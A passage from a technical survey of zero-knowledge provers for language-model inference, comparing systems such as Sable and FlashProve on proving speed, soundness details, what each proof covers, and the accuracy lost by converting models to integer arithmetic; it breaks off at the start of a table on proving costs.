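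The claim is not absurd, since a 3 GHz core runs 450 billion cycles in 150 seconds, or about 56 per parameter, which is enough for several multiplications in a small field. But the time per token also depends on the length of the text and on whether it includes opening the commitment to the weights, so the figure is weaker evidence than ZKTorch's slower but documented result.

At 150 seconds per token, a 512-token reply would take 21 hours to prove on one core. More cores should help, and Polyhedra's *Data-protective Proofs for Next-Generation AI* describes proofs that cover several generated tokens at once. Multiplying the single-core speed by the number of cores would be an extrapolation, and the result may be too high, because using 14 workers gave NanoZK only a 2.66-fold gain.

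The table compares the systems by proving time. It uses 124 million parameters for GPT-2, the peak rates for DeepProve and the later figure for zkAgent.

| System | Model | Text length | Hardware | Seconds per token | Picoseconds per parameter and token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 32 tokens (inferred) | 16-core CPU | 0.68 | 5,500 |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | Whole sequence | CPU server | 0.34 | 2,800 |
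| DeepProve | Gemma 3 (270 million) | Whole sequence | CPU server | 0.70 | 2,600 |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 512 tokens | CPU server | 0.30 | 2,400 |
| ZKTorch | GPT-J (6 billion) | 2 tokens | CPU server, 64 threads | 699 | 116,000 |
| ZKTorch | LLaMA-2-7B | 1 token | CPU server, 64 threads | 2,646 | 378,000 |
| zkPyTorch | Llama-3 (8 billion) | Not stated | One CPU core | 150 | 19,000 |

ZKTorch's proving time per token is high partly because the work on the weights is divided among only one or two tokens, whereas zkLLM spread it over 2,048. The systems for small models, DeepProve and zkAgent, compare better with zkLLM, which needed 289 picoseconds per parameter per token for OPT-125M on an A100 GPU. They took eight to ten times as long on CPUs, and their proofs also covered the choice of every token.

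## Proofs of models with 32 to 400 billion parameters, autumn 2026

In November 2026, two provers with public code handled far larger models than zkLLM had, each on a single GPU. Sable, which Solberg built at MoonMath.ai, proves replies from Qwen2.5-32B. FlashProve, from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, proves outputs of Llama 4 Maverick. This mixture-of-experts model has 400.7 billion parameters and uses 16.15 billion of them for each token. On these two models, both provers take less than one picosecond per active parameter per token, while zkLLM took 30 picoseconds on LLaMA-2-13B.

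Newer GPUs account for part of the difference. Much of the rest comes from arithmetic that takes less computation, because both systems replaced zkLLM's very large field with a small one, and its elliptic curves with error-correcting codes and hash trees.

### Smaller fields

A field element in zkLLM has about 255 bits, enough to hold any number that comes up in a transformer. GPUs multiply 32-bit numbers, and a 255-bit number fills eight 32-bit words, so multiplying two of them takes 8 × 8 = 64 word multiplications, plus the work of reducing the result modulo the prime. In FlashProve's 64-bit field, Goldilocks, a product takes four word multiplications. Sable's prime, 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, fits into one word, so one multiplication is enough.

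Smaller field elements also use less memory. Sable's prover commits to roughly 600 billion field elements for a text of 16,384 tokens. They take up 2.4 TB at four bytes each and would take up 19 TB at 32 bytes each.

A small field also makes a false proof more likely to pass. In the earlier matrix product modulo 101, a false polynomial could pass the check with a probability of up to 2/101. With Sable's prime the probability would be about one in a billion, but a GPU could try a billion variations of a false proof fairly quickly. Sable therefore draws the verifier's random numbers from a larger field with about 2¹²⁴ elements. Each is a list of four elements of the small field, much as a complex number is a pair of real numbers. The witness stays in the small field, so the first round of each sumcheck is still fast. The slower arithmetic starts in the second round, once a random number has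 entered the tables.

### Commitments from codes and hashes

A commitment on an elliptic curve takes some 120 multiplications of 256-bit numbers for each full-size entry, or nearly 8,000 multiplications of 32-bit words.

Sable and FlashProve instead encode the data with a Reed–Solomon code and hash the result. The code treats a list of N numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at more than N points (2N in Sable). Two different polynomials with N coefficients agree at fewer than N points, so in Sable, changing a single weight changes more than half of the encoded values. A verifier who checks a few of them at random will probably notice the change.

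Take the two weights 3 and 5, again modulo 101.

1. The prover reads the weights as f(X) = 3 + 5X and evaluates this at 1, −1, 10 and −10. The results are 8, 99, 53 and 54.
2. It hashes the values, then hashes pairs of hashes, and so on until one hash is left. This last hash is the commitment. To reveal one value later, the prover sends it with the neighboring hashes on the way up the tree, and the verifier recomputes the top.
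3. At the end of a sumcheck, the verifier needs the multilinear extension of the weights at a random point, say 10. For two weights the extension is the line 3 + 2r, so the prover claims the value 23.
4. The verifier opens a random pair of values at opposite points, say a = 53 and b = 54 at x = 10 and −10. It computes (a + b)/2 = 3 and (a − b)/(2x) = 5, which are the two weights, and combines them as (1 − 10) · 3 + 10 · 5 = 23. The pair 8 and 99 gives the same result.

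A prover who claimed 24 would fail at either pair. With longer lists, step 4 folds the list into one half as long instead of recovering the weights, so a column of 2²³ weights shrinks to a single number after 23 folds. The prover commits to shorter lists along the way, and the verifier checks at random places that each list follows from the one before. In Sable, the folds use fresh random numbers, and a sumcheck that runs alongside them connects the result to the point where the verifier needs the value.

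Encoding a column of this length with a fast transform takes about 24 multiplications per weight, and hashing adds roughly a hundred simple operations. Unlike KZG, the method needs no ceremony to create and destroy a secret number. Razzaq reports that Anthropic expects it to withstand quantum computers, which would break elliptic-curve cryptography.

The proofs, however, are much larger. A zkLLM proof for LLaMA-2-13B takes up 188 kB, while FlashProve's takes up 18.8 MB and Sable's takes up 141 MB (134.8 MiB) for a text of 4,096 tokens. Sable's verifier checks 153 random places because one is not enough to catch a careful cheater, and at each place the prover must reveal four encoded values from every column. If all 32 billion weights were in columns of 2²³, there would be about 3,800 columns, and the weights alone would add 9 MB to each proof. The proof also includes values from the witness's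 columns and hashes from the tree.

By the usual bound for a code that doubles the data, each check misses a badly wrong encoding with a probability of about 0.71, so all 153 checks miss it with a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶. The prover also has to solve a hash puzzle before learning which places to open. This takes about 2³⁰ attempts, and every new try requires that work again. Together, the checks and the puzzle give an error of about 2⁻¹⁰⁶, close to the 2⁻¹⁰³ that Solberg reports for the whole protocol.

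### Sums that could pass the prime

Ordinary intermediate values of a transformer come close in size to a 31-bit prime, and a proof that doesn't account for this is unsound. Suppose the prover divides 17 by 5 and rounds down, and the proof uses arithmetic modulo 101. The prover supplies the quotient q = 3 and the remainder R = 2, and the proof checks that 5q + R = 17 and that R is between 0 and 4. The false answer q = 23 with R = 3 also passes, because 5 · 23 + 3 = 118, which is 17 modulo 101. The proof must also show that q is at most 19, so that 5q + R cannot exceed 99.

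Solberg derives such bounds for every operation in the model and shows that, within them, an equation that holds modulo the prime also holds for ordinary integers. For some operations, this required changing the calculation. In attention, the prover multiplies softmax weights of up to 2¹⁰ by values between −127 and 127 and adds up the products. Over 16,384 tokens, the sum can reach 2¹⁴ · 2¹⁰ · 127 = 2,130,706,432 in either direction, and the prime is only one larger. Modulo the prime, a sum of 1 would equal a sum of −2,130,706,432. Sable therefore adds the products in blocks of 4,096 tokens, whose sums stay below 2²⁹, and rounds each block's sum before adding the sums together.

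The division in softmax needs similar care. On a text of about a million tokens, the sum of the exponentials in one row can reach 2³⁰, half the prime. The prover writes this sum as 2^E · δ + ρ, where δ has exactly 16 bits and ρ is smaller than 2^E. For example, 1,000,003 can only be written as 2⁴ · 62,500 + 3. Instead of dividing, the prover then looks up the rounded value of 2³²/62,500, which is 68,719, in a table of 32,768 entries and multiplies by it.

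Solberg shows that every operation in Sable has exactly one acceptable result. zkLLM accepted a row of softmax shares that missed its target slightly, so a dishonest prover could choose among many shifts that all passed. Sable prevents this, but the server has to run exactly Sable's integer model, whose answers differ somewhat from those of the original.

In FlashProve's 64-bit field, a sum can grow billions of times larger than Sable's limit before it reaches the prime, but each multiplication takes about four times as much computation and each element uses twice the memory.

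### More lookups than the field has elements

Sable proves its bounds and its non-linear functions with lookups, all in one table of 2²⁶ rows. The lookup argument, LogUp, rests on the same identity as zkLLM's tlookup, in which each value S in the list contributes a fraction 1/(X + S). The identity is unreliable if the number of entries in the list equals or exceeds the prime modulus. Modulo 101, a prover could submit a list of 101 sevens, although 7 is not in the table. At X = 10, each seven contributes 1/17, and the total is 101/17, which is 0. If the prover states that every table entry occurs zero times, both sides of the identity are 0 and the false list passes.

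This could not happen with zkLLM's 255-bit prime, but Sable needs about 700 billion lookups for a text of 16,384 tokens, more than 300 times its prime. Solberg's prover splits the lookups into at least 652 chunks of at most 2³⁰ lookups each and commits to separate counts for each chunk. The chunks share the table, so a single GKR proof covers the table's side of all of them.

The number of lookups is also a problem. After it learns X, zkLLM's prover computes all the fractions and commits to them. In Sable, X comes from the larger field, so each fraction would take up four ordinary field elements. Committing to 700 billion fractions would add 2.8 trillion elements, almost five times as many as in the whole witness.

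Sable's prover avoids this by adding the fractions in pairs, without dividing:

> n₀/q₀ + n₁/q₁ = (n₀q₁ + n₁q₀)/(q₀q₁)

For the list (3, 1, 3, 1) and X = 10, the fractions are 1/13, 1/11, 1/13 and 1/11. Each pair adds up to 24/143, or 24/42 modulo 101. Adding the two pairs gives 2,016/1,764, which is 97/47 modulo 101 and equals 30, the sum from the earlier example. The additions form a small layered circuit, so GKR can work backward from the final fraction to the list. The prover therefore commits only to the list and the counts, which both exist before the verifier picks X.

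### Two passes over the model

A witness of 2.4 TB fits neither on a GPU nor in the main memory of an ordinary server. The prover has to commit to the entire witness before it receives the random challenges, and it then works through the claims from the last layer to the first, so it can't simply process the layers in order and discard each one.

Sable's prover makes two passes. In the first, it runs the model layer by layer and commits to each layer's values. In the second, it works backward through the layers, recomputing each layer's values and proving them. It never holds more than one layer's witness at a time, which averages about 38 GB across the 64 layers. Storing only each layer's input for the second pass would take about 21 GB for a text of 16,384 tokens (16,384 × 5,120 × 64 four-byte numbers).

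The recomputation takes relatively little time, because running the model is much faster than proving it. Solberg puts Sable's peak host memory use at 188 GB.

Sable's prover uses the Fiat–Shamir method and hashes its messages to derive about a million challenges, and it must wait for each one before taking the next step. Solberg runs these hashes on the GPU as well, which avoids about a million exchanges with the CPU. Since the model's middle layers have the same structure, the prover also records the GPU's instructions for one layer and replays them for the others.

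### What Sable costs

Solberg ran all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B on one RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPU, along with two newer models. The table adds FlashProve's usual batch on an H100 for comparison. The last column uses nominal sizes for Sable's dense models and active parameter counts for Qwen3-30B-A3B (about 3.3 billion) and Llama 4 Maverick (16.15 billion).

| Prover | Model | Texts | Proving time | Picoseconds per active parameter and token |
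|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 1 × 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 0.71 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4 × 4,096 tokens | 253 s | 0.48 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 1 × 16,384 tokens | 398 s | 0.76 |
| Sable | Qwen3-32B | 1 × 4,096 tokens | 121.8 s | 0.93 |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 × 4,096 tokens | 84.7 s | 6.3 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 24 × 1,024 tokens | 221 s | 0.56 |

Proving four texts together takes 253 seconds, while proving them one after another would take 370. The difference is consistent with each run including about 39 seconds of work that does not depend on the number of texts. Most of that work is probably on the weights.

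One text of 16,384 tokens has as many tokens as the four shorter ones combined but takes 145 seconds longer. It also has 258 billion more attention scores, so each score takes about 0.56 nanoseconds. At this rate, all 344 billion scores take 193 seconds, or 49% of the total time. This is consistent with Solberg's statement that attention is about half of the work at this length.

Sable performs poorly on mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about a tenth as many parameters per token as Qwen2.5-32B, yet its proof is only 8% faster, because two large parts of the work shrink much less. The model has 1,536 attention heads in total, compared with 2,560, so it still computes 60% as many attention scores. And because each token uses 8 of 128 experts, each expert processes 256 tokens on average in a text of 4,096 tokens. Practically all 30 billion parameters are therefore used somewhere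 in the text, and each proof opens the commitment to all of them. FlashProve and Sable are about equally fast on dense models, but on mixtures of experts Solberg finds FlashProve 6 to 11 times faster per active parameter and token, even though it also hides the weights.

Given the overhead of 41 to 50, Solberg's own server for the integer model would process 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in about two seconds.

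Checking the 4,096-token proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core, and the slowest check across the three models takes 56 seconds. Because the proofs are large, Solberg describes Sable as a tool for auditors and others who can handle the downloads.

A recursive proof could shrink Sable's proofs. The client would receive only a small proof that Sable's verifier had accepted the large one. Most of the work this small proof must cover is hashing, so Solberg cut the verifier's work from 17.8 to 4.2 million hash steps. His prototype proves the constraints of each step in 2.8 microseconds, which would add about 12 seconds in total. He has not built the rest of the recursive prover, and he plans to add zero knowledge in its outer layers.

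### How Sable checks the choice of each token

A Sable proof covers every token of the reply and how the server chose it. At temperature 0, the server must take the token with the highest score. Otherwise it picks a token at random, in proportion to the softmax shares. For example, if three tokens have weights 5, 3 and 2, the total is 10, and a random number of 0.6 corresponds to position 6. The first token covers positions 0 to 4 and the second covers 5 to 7, so the second is the only valid choice.

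The seed for the random numbers is a hash of the weight commitment, the prompt, the sampling rule and a random number from the client. In a negotiation, the other side would supply the client's number. The agent's owner then can't choose the seed, but she can look at the resulting reply, claim a technical fault and ask for a new number. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals, or send their number only under an arrangement that obliges the server to answer.

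Even an honest prover has to refuse when an intermediate value leaves its permitted range, because the integer model then has no defined output. The client can confirm this by running the model if the weights are public, but would have to trust the owner if they are secret.

### What a FlashProve proof covers

FlashProve takes a third party's 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick and converts it to an integer model with tables for the non-linear functions. The 400.7 billion weights take up 200 GB at 4 bits each. One 80 GB GPU is enough because the weights stay in the host's memory and the prover streams them through the GPU in layer-sized pieces. Solberg gives the total host memory as about 260 GB, while Razzaq and Pogorelec give 290 GB.

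The most quoted figure is 110 tokens per second. It counts every token that passes through the model, including the prompt, and each request is limited to 1,024 tokens. By default, a proof checks the choice of only one token. According to Solberg, it shows that the model scores the token after the window highest, given everything in the window. The owner of a bargaining agent could therefore write "we accept your offer" herself, put it in the window and get a valid proof that her model would add a full stop, even though the model did not write the acceptance.

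Proving each token of a 100-token reply this way would take 100 windows, or about 15 minutes on one GPU at the full-batch rate. The verifier would have to download 1.9 GB of proofs and spend about 28 minutes checking them. If only checked tokens are counted, FlashProve's default speed is about 0.1 tokens per second rather than 110.

An optional policy checks all the tokens of a stored reply in one proof, but its criterion is looser than requiring each token to have the highest score. Some tolerance is probably unavoidable if an ordinary server generated the reply, because the integer model and the original give the highest score to different tokens at 7 to 9% of positions. A strict check would therefore reject almost every reply of 100 tokens. The tolerance also gives a dishonest owner some freedom to replace tokens, and how much depends on the criterion.

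FlashProve doesn't check random sampling under either policy. It also accepts a truncated reply as a complete, shorter one, so an agent could still drop a condition from the end of an offer. Sable is clearly ahead in how much a single proof covers.

### Batches and the life of a commitment

The throughput of 111 tokens per second also depends on proving 24 requests together. Both this rate and the 59 seconds for a single request are consistent with a batch taking about 52 seconds plus 7 seconds per request. By this formula, a batch of 64 would take 500 seconds, compared with 531 seconds at the rate of 123 tokens per second that Razzaq quotes from the project's performance guide. Increasing the batch from 24 to 64 requests raises throughput by only 11%, and the guide warns that the larger batch is unreliable on cards with 80 GB.

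Verifying a proof takes 21 seconds with 1 processor thread and still takes 17 seconds with 24, so most of the work must consist of steps that depend on each other. A client with many proofs to check would do better to check one on each thread.

Each commitment to the weights can be used for only a limited number of batches. Every proof reveals some encoded values, and in Sable these add up until a client can reconstruct the weights. The usual remedy is to mix random numbers into the data before encoding it. The revealed values then carry no information about the weights, as long as they don't outnumber the random numbers. Each batch uses up some of the random numbers, and Solberg puts the limit for FlashProve at 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, that is 16.5 million requests, which explains the 16 million that Anthropic gives.

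One GPU proving full batches continuously would take almost five years to reach the limit, while a thousand GPUs would take less than two days. The provider would then need only another 39 minutes to make a new commitment, but someone would also have to vouch that it belongs to the same model. For a bargaining agent, the auditor would have to come back to do this. Clients who insist on a batch of their own use up 24 times as much of the supply per request.

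Song's FlashProve-Next has no such limit. It opens the encoded weights inside the proof, where the verifier never sees them.

### What the Lean proofs cover

FlashProve includes proofs of its protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. It also includes a verifier written in Lean and a proof that this verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The Lean verifier is slow, so there is a faster one in C++ for daily use. Pogorelec reports that the two verifiers agreed on every test proof.

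The Lean proofs do not cover the C++ and CUDA programs, which the developers only tested. Anthropic also does not promise that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code describe exactly the same system. Someone has to read the Lean statements and compare them by hand, and the project includes a visual tool for this.

These gaps matter more to a model's owner than to the person checking a proof. Soundness depends only on the verifier, so even a badly broken prover cannot get a false statement past a correct verifier, and a suspicious client can always run the slow Lean version. The owner, however, relies on the prover to keep the weights secret. If the prover's code used predictable random numbers, for example, the proofs could reveal the weights and still pass every check. A company that wants to protect a valuable model would therefore have to audit the prover conventionally.

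Anthropic hopes such proofs could be used in consumer products and internal security, and help verify that companies comply with rules on the pace of AI development. Under such rules, a regulator might want to know that a data center is serving a model instead of training a new one. A proof alone cannot establish this, because it does not show which machine did the computation or when.

### Attestable's figure

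On August 11, 2026, three months before FlashProve, the start-up Attestable announced $20 million in seed funding and its own prover. It reported 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion parameters. According to noze, Attestable wrote that others had considered practical zero-knowledge proofs impossible and that it had solved the problem. Attestable called its benchmarks alpha results from a single H100, and described the 16,000-token limit and the use of integers for matrix products as temporary.

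At 53 tokens per second, the prover would take 0.61 picoseconds per parameter per token. That is between FlashProve's 0.56 and Sable's 0.71 for a single text of 4,096 tokens, so the speed is believable. The evidence for it is weaker, however, because it comes from the company's announcement, whereas anyone with a suitable GPU can run FlashProve or Sable and repeat the measurement. The comparison also assumes that Attestable's proofs cover about as much as those of FlashProve and Sable, and FlashProve's default policy shows how much a rate in tokens per second can leave out.

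## What conversion to integers costs in accuracy

Sable and FlashProve prove integer versions of language models, which don't always produce the same text as the originals. On Qwen2.5-32B, Sable's version ranks a different next token first at about one position in seven. Its answers to exam questions and math problems are only slightly worse than the original's, but it loses more accuracy than ordinary 8-bit formats do.

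### Why a proof needs exact arithmetic

The original models use floating-point numbers, whose rounding depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If the two small numbers are added first, their sum is 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Both the kernel (the program that performs an operation on the GPU) and the batch size can change this order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that replies vary even at temperature 0, both from commercial services and on a user's own hardware.

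These tiny differences can change which token the model writes when two tokens have almost the same score, and every later token depends on that choice. Patodiya (2026), in *Same Request, Different Answer*, measured the effect on AI agents in 80 episodes with several rounds of tool use, changing only whether the server used prefix caching, which reuses stored values when a prompt begins with text the server has already processed. Turning it on changed the agent's course in 36.2% of episodes at 16-bit precision and in 75.0% with 4-bit weights.

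With caching off, all 800 repeated episodes matched to the last bit. Cached runs also repeated exactly when Patodiya restored the cache to the same state, although the request does not include information about that state. An operator who controls all such conditions can therefore make floating-point results repeatable.

Proving them would still be very slow, because a finite field has no floating-point operations. Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, found that simulating them could make proving more than 1,200 times slower than with suitable integers. At that factor, a one-minute proof would take 20 hours. Integer sums are the same in any order, and a proof can handle them directly as long as they stay below the prime. (Some cheaper checks accept small floating-point differences, but they give only statistical evidence.)

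### One dot product in integers

If a token is represented by the numbers 0.82, −1.37 and 2.45, and one column of weights is 0.31, 0.12 and −0.27, their exact dot product is −0.5717. A simplified version of Sable's procedure has four steps.

1. The token's numbers arrive as multiples of 1/1,024, which makes them 840, −1,403 and 2,509. To fit them into the range from −127 to 127, the model divides by the smallest sufficient power of two, here 32, and rounds. The results are 26, −44 and 78, in units of 1/32.
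2. The weights are already integers of the same size. In units of 1/256, they are 79, 31 and −69.
3. The model adds up the products without rounding: 26 · 79 − 44 · 31 − 78 · 69 = −4,692. The unit is now 1/8,192.
4. To return to units of 1/1,024, the model divides by 8. The result is −586.5, and Sable's rule rounds halves up, to −586.

The output represents −0.5723, which is off by about 0.1%. The rules must also specify how to round halves, because otherwise both −586 and −587 would be valid results in this halfway case. For an output c, Sable's proof requires −4,692 + 4 − 8c to lie between 0 and 7, which only −586 satisfies. The prover also has to show that 32 was the smallest sufficient power of two, because it could otherwise change the result by choosing a coarser scale.

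The usual formula for 8-bit quantization divides the largest value by 127 to get the step size, which would be about 0.019 here. Sable instead uses a step of about 0.031, or 1/32, which is a power of two. Using powers of two turns later divisions into simple bit shifts, but it can lose up to one bit of precision.

A single large value causes a much larger error. If the token's list also contained the number 100, the model would have to divide by 1,024 instead of 32. The other three numbers would become 1, −1 and 2, and their part of the dot product would be −0.35 instead of −0.57. Transformers often produce such outliers. Solberg therefore multiplies the lists by a fixed random rotation and adjusts the weights to compensate, which leaves the floating-point result unchanged. In a list of 5,120 numbers, the rotation spreads a single value of 100 over all of them, at a typical size of 1.4 each.

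### From image classifiers to language models

Earlier systems also used scaled integers, and their developers mostly reported small losses: almost none for the ZKML compiler's image classifiers, and a rise of about 0.1% in perplexity for LLaMA-2-13B with zkLLM. Gailly and colleagues report no significant loss for DeepProve on GPT-2 and Gemma 3.

Yoon and colleagues object that each research group working on language models tested its number format only on the models in its own paper. A format that works for GPT-2 may fail on a larger model.

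Smaller fields also allow less precision than zkLLM had. In Sable's field, a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers reaches about a quarter of the prime. With 16-bit numbers, the sum of just two products could exceed the prime, so the model has to use less precise numbers.

Yoon and colleagues tested nine language models to find out which parts of a model need the most precision. They simulated the rounding in ordinary software so they could try many formats without building a prover for each, then measured selected formats in a modified version of DeepProve. Rounding the activations, the values that pass between operations, did considerably more damage than rounding the weights to the same number of bits. In several large models, the most damage came from the table for the inverse square root in normalization. Making only that table more precise restored almost all of the original quality.

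A likely reason is that the inverse square root changes fast near zero. In a table with 65,536 evenly spaced inputs from 0 to 100, the outputs for the first two inputs above zero would be 25.6 and 18.1, and the table could not represent any value between them. Sable avoids this by first shifting each input into a fixed range, as in its softmax division, so a table of 49,152 entries covers small and large inputs with similar relative precision.

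The simulation leaves some operations, including attention scoring, in floating point, so a fully integer model could lose more accuracy than Yoon and colleagues measured.

### How much Sable's models lose

Solberg compared Sable's integer models with the original 16-bit models and with two common 8-bit versions that were not designed for proofs. One, FP8, uses 8-bit floating-point numbers, and the other, SmoothQuant, uses 8-bit integers for matrix products.

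Each version of Qwen2.5-32B made 296,815 predictions on text from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K has 1,319 grade-school math problems. "Same top token" is the share of positions in WikiText-2 where a version and the original score the same next token highest.

| Model | Version | Change in perplexity | Same top token | MMLU | GSM8K |
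|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Original | – | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| | FP8 | +0.7% | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| | SmoothQuant | +1.6% | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| | Sable | +8.3% | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Original | – | – | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| | FP8 | +0.5% | 94.8% | 81.9% | 94.3% |
| | SmoothQuant | +1.7% | 92.4% | 81.8% | 94.2% |
| | Sable | +6.6% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Original | – | – | 79.6% | 92.7% |
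| | FP8 | +0.3% | 95.9% | 79.3% | 92.2% |
| | SmoothQuant | −0.4% | 95.5% | 79.5% | 92.1% |
| | Sable | +1.9% | 88.7% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

For Qwen2.5-32B, perplexity rises from 5.151 to 5.580, so the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token falls from 19.4% to 17.9%. The top token changes at 13.7% of positions, but the share of positions where it is correct only falls from 62.0% to 60.4%. Most changes must therefore either replace one wrong token with another or offset each other, with wrong tokens becoming correct about as often as correct ones become wrong.

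The loss of 1.4 points on MMLU is about 200 questions. On GSM8K, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B solves about eight fewer problems than the original, which is too small a difference to be good evidence of a loss in accuracy. The evidence is better for Qwen3-32B, where the original solved 54 problems that the integer version missed, and the integer version solved 31 that the original missed.

Much of Qwen3-32B's loss of accuracy on math problems came from a change in the style of its answers. The integer version began 527 answers with informal step-by-step reasoning, while the original began 92 that way. The integer version got 89.2% of those answers right, compared with 94.2% of its direct answers. SmoothQuant also changed the style of 324 answers but scored slightly higher than the original, so this style alone does not guarantee a lower score.

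Sampling also changes slightly. At positive temperatures, Sable rounds a token's probability to zero if it is less than about 1/8,192 of the top token's probability, so very unlikely tokens are never sampled.

### What more precision would cost

Solberg looked for the source of the loss on Qwen2.5-32B by making individual steps of the integer model more precise and measuring how much of the perplexity gap disappeared. Rounding the queries and keys, the two lists of numbers that attention multiplies to get each score, mattered most. Using 12 bits for them instead of 8 removed 37% of the gap, and the integer model's top token matched the original model's at 88.6% of positions. A floating-point softmax, a finer activation function and a more precise projection in the feed-forward part each changed the gap by 3% or less. New calibration text hardly helped either.

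The cause of the remaining 63% has not been measured. Solberg suspects the 8-bit activations that enter every weight matrix and the 8-bit values that attention averages. This would fit Yoon and colleagues' finding that activations are more sensitive than weights.

Sable cannot yet prove the version with 12-bit queries and keys. Its scores would reach 2³⁰, but the table for the exponentials has only 2²³ entries, so the prover would have to round every score first. Solberg estimates that the rounding would multiply the proving time by 1.30 for 4,096 tokens and by 1.68 for 16,384. A proof would then take about two minutes instead of 92.5 seconds for the shorter text, and about eleven minutes instead of under seven for the longer one. The increase is greater for longer texts because attention accounts for more of the work.

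Some changes to the conversion improve accuracy without slowing the proof. For example, Sable uses one table of exponentials for all attention heads. The table fixes the combined scale of queries and keys, but that scale can be divided between them in different ways. An earlier calibration of the Qwen3 models made the keys' scale so coarse that the keys in most layers used only about 2 of their 8 bits. Choosing the division with the least rounding noise removed 23% of the perplexity gap for Qwen3-32B and 53% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and raised their MMLU scores by 2.6 and 3.0 points. Solberg did not apply this method to Qwen2.5-32B, so that model's 8.3% may not be the best the current proof system allows.

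The best remedy differs between models. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 12-bit queries and keys would remove the entire remaining gap on the tested text. For Qwen3-32B, they would remove only 21%, while one more bit at the input to the last matrix of the feed-forward part would remove 46%. The existing proof system could handle that extra bit, but in a test with an earlier calibration, the bit raised the MMLU score and lowered the GSM8K score, so Solberg left it out.

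In Sable, a range check takes one lookup whether the number has 8 bits or 24. Extra precision can therefore add little overhead until a value outgrows a table or approaches the prime, and then it adds a lot. In their DeepProve measurements, Yoon and colleagues found that using fewer bits or smaller tables did not necessarily reduce total overhead in proportion. Choosing the precision separately for each operation makes more sense than using as few bits as possible everywhere.

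### FlashProve's mismatch rates

According to Solberg, FlashProve's integer model had mismatch rates of 6.8% and 9.4% against a 16-bit model on two sets of WikiText-2 text. Sable's mismatch rates are 13.7% for Qwen2.5-32B, 17.6% for Qwen3-32B and 11.3% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. FlashProve's larger field makes a smaller loss of accuracy plausible, but these rates are not enough to establish it.

The main problem is that the models differ. If a model's top two tokens often have nearly equal probabilities, its top token will change more often, even with rounding errors of the same size. Sable's rates differ by more than six points between the two Qwen3 models. The rates also depend on the text, as the difference between FlashProve's two sets shows. FlashProve starts from 4-bit weights, and if the 16-bit model in the comparison has the original weights, the mismatch includes the error from reducing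 them to 4 bits.

FlashProve reports no task benchmarks, so the effect of integer conversion on the model's answers is unknown. A fair comparison would run the same model on the same text in both number formats.

### Serving the integer model

An operator who wants Sable proofs has to serve the integer model. If mismatches were independent and as frequent as in WikiText-2, only about 5% of 20-token replies from the original Qwen2.5-32B would match the integer model's, although the share could be higher for replies that are more predictable than encyclopedia text. In the negotiation, the auditor would also have to examine the integer version, because the other side will receive its answers.

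Solberg also checked how often an intermediate value leaves its permitted range, which would force an honest prover to refuse. He found no such case in any of the three models, in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences designed to cause one, such as random bytes and one token repeated 4,096 times. Someone who knew the weights could still search for an input that pushes a value out of range.

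Serving an integer model can be as fast as serving an ordinary one, at least for a single conversation. The table gives Solberg's measurements for Qwen2.5-32B on one RTX PRO 6000 GPU, with 4,096-token prompts and 512-token replies. Sable's integer model ran on his own server, and the other two ran on SGLang, a widely used serving program.

| Version | Decoding, 1 request | First token, 1 request | Decoding, 32 requests | First tokens, 32 requests |
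|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | 27.5 tokens/s | 1.24 s | 428.5 tokens/s | 38.8 s |
| FP8 | 25.3 tokens/s | 0.46 s | 542.0 tokens/s | 14.6 s |
| Original, 16-bit | 21.0 tokens/s | 0.72 s | 269.7 tokens/s | 23.2 s |

When a GPU handles a single request, it spends most of the time reading the weights, which take up 8 bits each in both Sable and FP8. A complete reply takes about 20 seconds with Sable and 21 with FP8, so a bargaining agent on its own GPU would lose no time by using Sable.

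A busy server would lose more speed. With 32 requests, Sable decodes at 79% of FP8's speed, and prefill takes 2.7 times as long. Including prefill, it generates 213 tokens per second, 58% of FP8's 366. That is still slightly faster than the original model, which generates 196, partly because its 16-bit weights left too little memory to process all 32 requests at once.

Some of the gap to FP8 comes from software that Solberg could improve. His server processes only two prompts at a time during prefill and uses an older type of kernel for matrix products. It decodes the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B particularly slowly, at 5 tokens per second for a single request.

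The slower prefill also makes the overhead of Sable's proofs look smaller. For 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, a proof takes 50 times as long as running the integer model on Solberg's server, but about 90 times as long as running the FP8 version on SGLang.

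## Where proving time and memory go

An overhead of 50 or 90 combines several kinds of work, and a faster chip or a better algorithm often speeds up only one of them. In November 2026, Xia and colleagues measured how much time each operation takes in six provers. Which operation takes the most time depends on the proof system and the length of the text. Some proofs also run out of memory on machines that are otherwise fast enough.

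### Cost shares in six provers

Xia and colleagues studied zkLLM, DeepProve and ZKTorch for inference, VeriLoRA for fine-tuning, VeriDP for training that protects the privacy of individual examples, and Expander, a GKR prover from Polyhedra that works with several commitment schemes. They sorted each prover's running time into eight categories, such as generating the witness, lookups, and opening commitments. They ran most configurations three times after a warm-up and used the median. The provers use different fields and security levels, so each category's share of the running time is easier to compare across provers than the absolute times.

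| Prover | Computation | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
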